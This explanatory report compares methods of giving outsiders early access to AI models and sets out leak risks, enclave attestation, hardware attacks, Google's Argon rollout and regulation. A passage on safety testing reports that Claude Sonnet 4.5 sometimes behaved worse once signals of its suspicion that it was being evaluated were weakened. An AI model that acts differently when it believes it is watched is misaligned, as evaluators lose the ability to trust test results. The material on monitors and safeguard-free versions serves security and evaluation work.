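A developer can give outsiders early access to a model by sending them the whole file, letting them use the model on servers the developer controls, or bringing them into its offices. Tighter methods expose less of the model but let outsiders do less with it. With any method, the risk of a leak depends partly on how many people take part.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

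If n people have access and each independently leaks with probability p:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 100 people, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The risk also grows with time. If each person's chance of leaking is 0.1% per month, the chance that at least one of 100 people leaks within a year is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200).

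The 0.1% is an illustration, because nobody knows how many people have had early access to a model without leaking. The real figure also varies from person to person, since a hobbyist who filled in a form has less to lose than a bank employee whose manager would find out.

People don't act independently either. About 20 Sora testers planned their protest together, and people at the same company share computers, managers and habits. Suppose 1,000 people work at ten companies of equal size. Each company has a 10% chance of being careless, and everyone at a careless company has a 1% chance of leaking, while nobody at a careful one leaks. The average is still 0.1% per person, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to 48%:

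1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^100))^10 = 48%

In this example, excluding the careless companies would remove all the risk, but halving the number of users at every company would not. The formula also leaves out faults in the developer's own system. If a flaw in the login page lets anyone in, the model can leak even if every approved user is careful.

### A downloadable copy

A downloadable copy is the most useful kind of access for researchers because they can examine and retrain the model freely. It is also the riskiest, because the developer cannot recall copies and a watermark can only help identify who leaked one.

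Sending copies therefore suits models whose early spread would do little harm, such as Stability AI's image generators, which the company was going to publish within weeks anyway. If a developer never intends to publish a model, one careless recipient can make it public permanently.

### Encrypted weights on the customer's machines

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, but the developer may not want them to have the weights. Encrypting the file for delivery isn't enough, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever administers an ordinary computer can read its memory. Techniques for calculating with encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

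Confidential computing offers a way round this. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's operating system and administrator cannot read. The design in the guide, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also follows in outline, works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file. A separate key-release service holds the key.
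2. The customer's machine loads an approved program into the enclave. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a secret that can be traced to the manufacturer. This proof is called attestation. The statement also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this enclave can read.
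4. The key-release service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If either is wrong, it refuses to send the key.
5. If both are right, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. The customer sends requests and receives answers but never sees the weights.

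*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program has a bug that lets someone print the contents of its memory, the service will still release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the company hosting the machine both inspect the source code, then build the program separately and check that the results match. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, the developer also has to remove that version from the approved list, or an attacker could run it to obtain the key.

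The key-release service needs protection too. If it sits in the developer's ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over that account can change the rules and give themselves the key. For especially risky models, the guide suggests keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to start the model.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's recent chips encrypt the links between the main processor and the graphics processors, which have to pass their own attestation. Researchers disagree about whether the newer chips also encrypt the graphics processor's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, unlike its predecessor, the H100, while *CloakLM* (2026) describes both generations as controlling who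 can read the memory but storing the weights there unencrypted. The difference would matter to someone able to read the memory chips directly, but not to an ordinary administrator.

The customer mainly loses the freedom to examine or retrain the weights, except in ways the approved program allows. The extra encryption also slows the model, but by less than 7% for one with eight billion parameters and by almost nothing for one with 70 billion, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

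The arrangement that NVIDIA proposes for companies with secret models also prevents the developer from seeing the customer's requests or the model's answers. This is attractive to a hospital with patient records. But for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, it would prevent Anthropic from noticing a customer's employee using the model to break into other companies.

The developer can stop this kind of access by refusing the next request for a key, although a machine already running the model may carry on until someone restarts it. The customer still has the encrypted file, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could keep such a file for years in the hope of finding a way to decrypt it.

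### Attacks by someone who has the machine

In October 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces.

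The Intel and AMD processors they attacked encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secrets. On a fully updated Intel machine, they recovered a secret used for attestation and could then sign a false statement that a program was running in an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a different computer's attestation.

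If a developer's key-release service accepted a false statement, it would send the key to a machine that didn't protect the weights, and the machine's owner could copy them. The developer would then be no better protected than if it had sent the weights as an ordinary file.

Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks of this kind outside what its products are meant to prevent. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. This position is reasonable for a cloud data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such attacks require access to the machine, so guarded buildings resist them better. The same position is a poor answer for a developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer, because the customer has the machine and is the party the encryption is supposed to keep out.

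Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with an update. They suggest releasing secrets only to machines in known secure places, or only to individual processors on an approved list. A developer with a dozen customers could manage such a list, but an approved processor could still be on a customer's premises, within reach of its staff. A data centre run by a company that neither side controls would be safer, although some customers want to host the model themselves to avoid relying on an outside company.

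Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system for graphics processors, calls it proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, so the scarcity of published attacks is only weak evidence that it is secure.

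There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a company's model weights by these methods. Even imperfect protection would have stopped many of the people who have leaked models so far. The employee who uploaded miqu only had to copy a file, but with confidential computing they would have had to attack a server, which takes skill, time and a much stronger motive than enthusiasm.

### Who protects weights this way

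Google is the clearest example among the leading developers. In 2025 it announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA presented this as a service for governments, hospitals and banks that could not use the public cloud. IT-Online reported that confidential computing would also protect sensitive code in the models from unauthorised access. By April 2026 another company, Cirrascale, was offering Gemini on the same system in its own data centres, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

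Other companies use the technology mainly to protect customers' data. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explains in its *Confidential Computing Primer* how it runs its models so that the cloud operator cannot read the machine's memory. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) describe similar protections for Apple's AI service on Google's cloud. They also announce that Intel can now check attestations for some Google customers before a key is released, so those customers don't have to rely on Google to check its own machines.

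Mistral could not easily have used this method for miqu. It gave customers the model in 2023, and even two years later *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, offered the H100 with confidential computing for regular use.

### Hosted access, by key or by named person

The two senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 asked whether it had considered hosted access for LLaMA. Hosted access would have prevented the torrent, but the researchers could not have retrained the model as they liked, examined it closely or relied on the same version being available a year later.

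A login tied to a named person and their own phone or security device is harder to share than an ordinary key. The better devices resist phishing because they respond only to the genuine website, so a user cannot give a fake one a working code.

Someone determined to share access can still type in a friend's questions and send back the answers. But this is slow, and every request appears under the name of the person who sent it.

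Named access is inconvenient for automated work, and many customers want to use these models that way. A program that checks a company's code overnight cannot touch a security device, so the company will ask for a key that works unattended. The developer can limit that key to one server and one model, but someone has to set this up correctly for every customer. Named access also lets the developer see what each person asks, and a bank looking for flaws in its own systems may not want an AI company to have a record of those questions.

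Developers can restrict hosted access further by offering a model only through a particular tool. Google did this in July 2026 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws. Governments and selected partners could use it through CodeMender, Google's code-repair program, but Google had not published a way to send requests to the model directly, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. This would have limited a stranger with a stolen login to the tool's functions, which are less flexible than the model itself, but it would have limited safety testers in the same way.

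### Work on the developer's premises

In the most restrictive arrangement, outsiders visit the developer and use its computers, without bringing in phones or storage devices. They could even examine the weights directly. The developer can end the visit at any moment, but the visitors can still leak whatever they remember or manage to smuggle out.

Visitors can't use their own computers or usual software, and may not be able to bring confidential data. Safety testers also have to run secret tests on a machine owned by the company whose model is being tested. The method doesn't suit large programmes. A room with ten desks, used for four-week visits, could take about 130 people a year, fewer than half the number who tested Sora.

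| Method | What can leak | Can the developer stop it? | What the outsider gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable copy | The complete model | No | Very little, apart from the licence's limits |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's machines | Answers, or the complete model if an attack succeeds | It can refuse new keys, but cannot recall weights that someone has extracted | Examining the weights and retraining freely |
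| Hosted access by key | Use of the model and its answers | Yes, once it notices | The weights, privacy from the developer and a guaranteed supply |
| Hosted access for named people and devices | Answers, and use through a willing insider | Yes, one person at a time | Also anonymity and some automated work |
| Developer's premises | Memories, notes and smuggled files | It can end the visit | Also their own equipment, and much of their time and independence |

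### Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon

At the end of September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model that can find and repair serious software flaws without human help. Google first gave it to selected security teams. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

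The teams received Argon through the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched on 2 September. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, it gives defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills. Four Flynn, a Google security executive, said in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that it launched with more than 650 partner organisations, including governments, hospitals, and energy and telephone companies. Flynn said early access gave these partners an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers could use similar abilities.

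Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page requires each user to sign in individually with a phishing-resistant second check. Partners may give access to the most advanced security model only to their own staff who defend systems, respond to incidents or test security, and must keep track of who uses it. They may not share or resell access. Google also examines each organisation's security history and ethical record, but the page does not mention background checks on individual employees.

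These conditions make it harder to share a login casually, and should help Google or the partner identify someone who does. They don't make a leak unlikely across so many organisations. If ten people at each of 650 partners had access, and each had a 0.1% chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be above 99%. Fewer partners may have received Argon, and the true probability may be much lower. But a developer running a programme this large can't count on every user behaving well, so it should plan to detect and cancel stolen access.

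Google did plan for some misuse. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), the company said monitors would watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop the model when necessary. Google was also letting the US government examine the model before release, under the voluntary federal scheme.

The defenders' version came without the safeguards that make Argon refuse hacking-related requests, because security teams have to imitate attackers. A stolen Fairwind login would therefore give a stranger hacking help that the public version refuses, even after the public release. Monitors strict enough to stop a stranger's attack may also interrupt honest testing. Google was still adjusting the safeguards in response to early users.

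According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Argon became available to everyone on 13 October, so the defenders' head start lasted about two weeks. This was enough time to find flaws but probably not to fix most of them, judging by how slowly maintainers fixed the ones that Mythos Preview had found. Wiz, a security company using Argon, found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. When Google announced the model, it did not say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. The defenders' lasting advantage may be their access to the version without safeguards, provided that version does not leak.

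### What rules and company commitments require

Much of the current guidance on protecting weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for the top two levels, provided that the hardware resists physical attacks, the encryption key is created and kept inside the enclave, and someone audits and signs the program that runs there.

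The attacks of 2025 made the hardware condition harder to meet. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude such attacks from what their processors protect against, so a developer also needs a guarded building. The most secure systems probably always needed one, but this requirement makes it hard for an ordinary customer's server room to qualify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turned several such measures into commitments. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outside attackers. They keep a register of the devices and places that hold weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access them. The code also lists confidential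 computing as a measure, and signatories agree to report serious security breaches to the EU within days.

A developer could hardly keep such a register if it emailed download links to thousands of researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA. However, the code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, so it still allows gated downloads of ordinary research models. Meta declined to sign the code.

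California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by people inside or outside the company, and can be penalised for not following their published plans. The law does not prescribe how developers give early access. It requires them to report unauthorised access to weights only if the access leads to death or injury.

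Based on what is publicly known, that reporting duty would not have covered contractors' access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, because they used a hosted model and no injuries were reported. The EU's security commitment covers unauthorised access as well as theft, but most of its detailed measures also concern weights. Both sets of rules are better suited to preventing leaks of weights, as happened with miqu, than to preventing contractors from using a hosted model without authorisation.

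The developers' own policies have a similar emphasis. Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to set how well the company should protect weights as models become more dangerous. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would document how its protections against theft applied when a model ran in a partner's environment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for limiting people's access to what their work requires. Applying that limit to every account would directly address the contractor problem.

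### What safety testers lose when access is narrow

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) concludes that testers who can only send requests and read replies can miss faults and may give a model a clean result it doesn't deserve. These testers have to guess which requests might cause trouble, while a tester who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a request would alter the chance of a harmful reply, and then search for the worst ones.

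In tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often produced remarks that it seemed to be under evaluation. Anthropic's researchers, who had the weights, weakened the internal signals associated with that suspicion and found that the model sometimes behaved worse, according to the company's 2025 system card. Someone who could only read the model's replies could not have run this experiment.

Recent proposals, such as the interface that Charnock and colleagues suggested for white-box tests, try to give testers deeper access to a model without letting them keep a copy. In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued that testers need protection as well as developers, because a developer that saw the test questions could train the model to pass. An enclave could hold both the weights and the test questions,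 run the test and release only the score.

Security specialists have good reason to be cautious about deeper access. Enclaves normally block the tools that programmers use to look inside a running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a developer lets an enclave run with those tools on, an attacker can watch what happens inside and could probably also decrypt the weights outside the enclave. But a white-box tester wants to look inside the running model. The developer can approve particular measurements in advance, which works for a standard test but not for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

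Measurements can also leak information about the weights. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the system each day. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits on the systems that hold its weights. At 1 GB a day, a 500 GB model would take about 16 months to copy out.

The same limit would obstruct honest research. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers, of two bytes each, for every piece of text it reads:

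100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB

The tester would reach the daily limit after 500 pieces of text, which add up to about a page. To study longer texts, the tester would have to analyse the numbers on the developer's servers and take away only the results. This is possible if the developer provides enough computing power and lets the tester install software there, but each new program needs a security check.

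The small number of testers is a reason to give them deeper access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten testers and 63% with 1,000 customers. A leak by a tester could be worse, especially if it included the weights or a version without safeguards. But a developer worried about leaks can reduce the risk much more by trimming a long list of customers and contractors than by keeping a few testers from looking inside the model.
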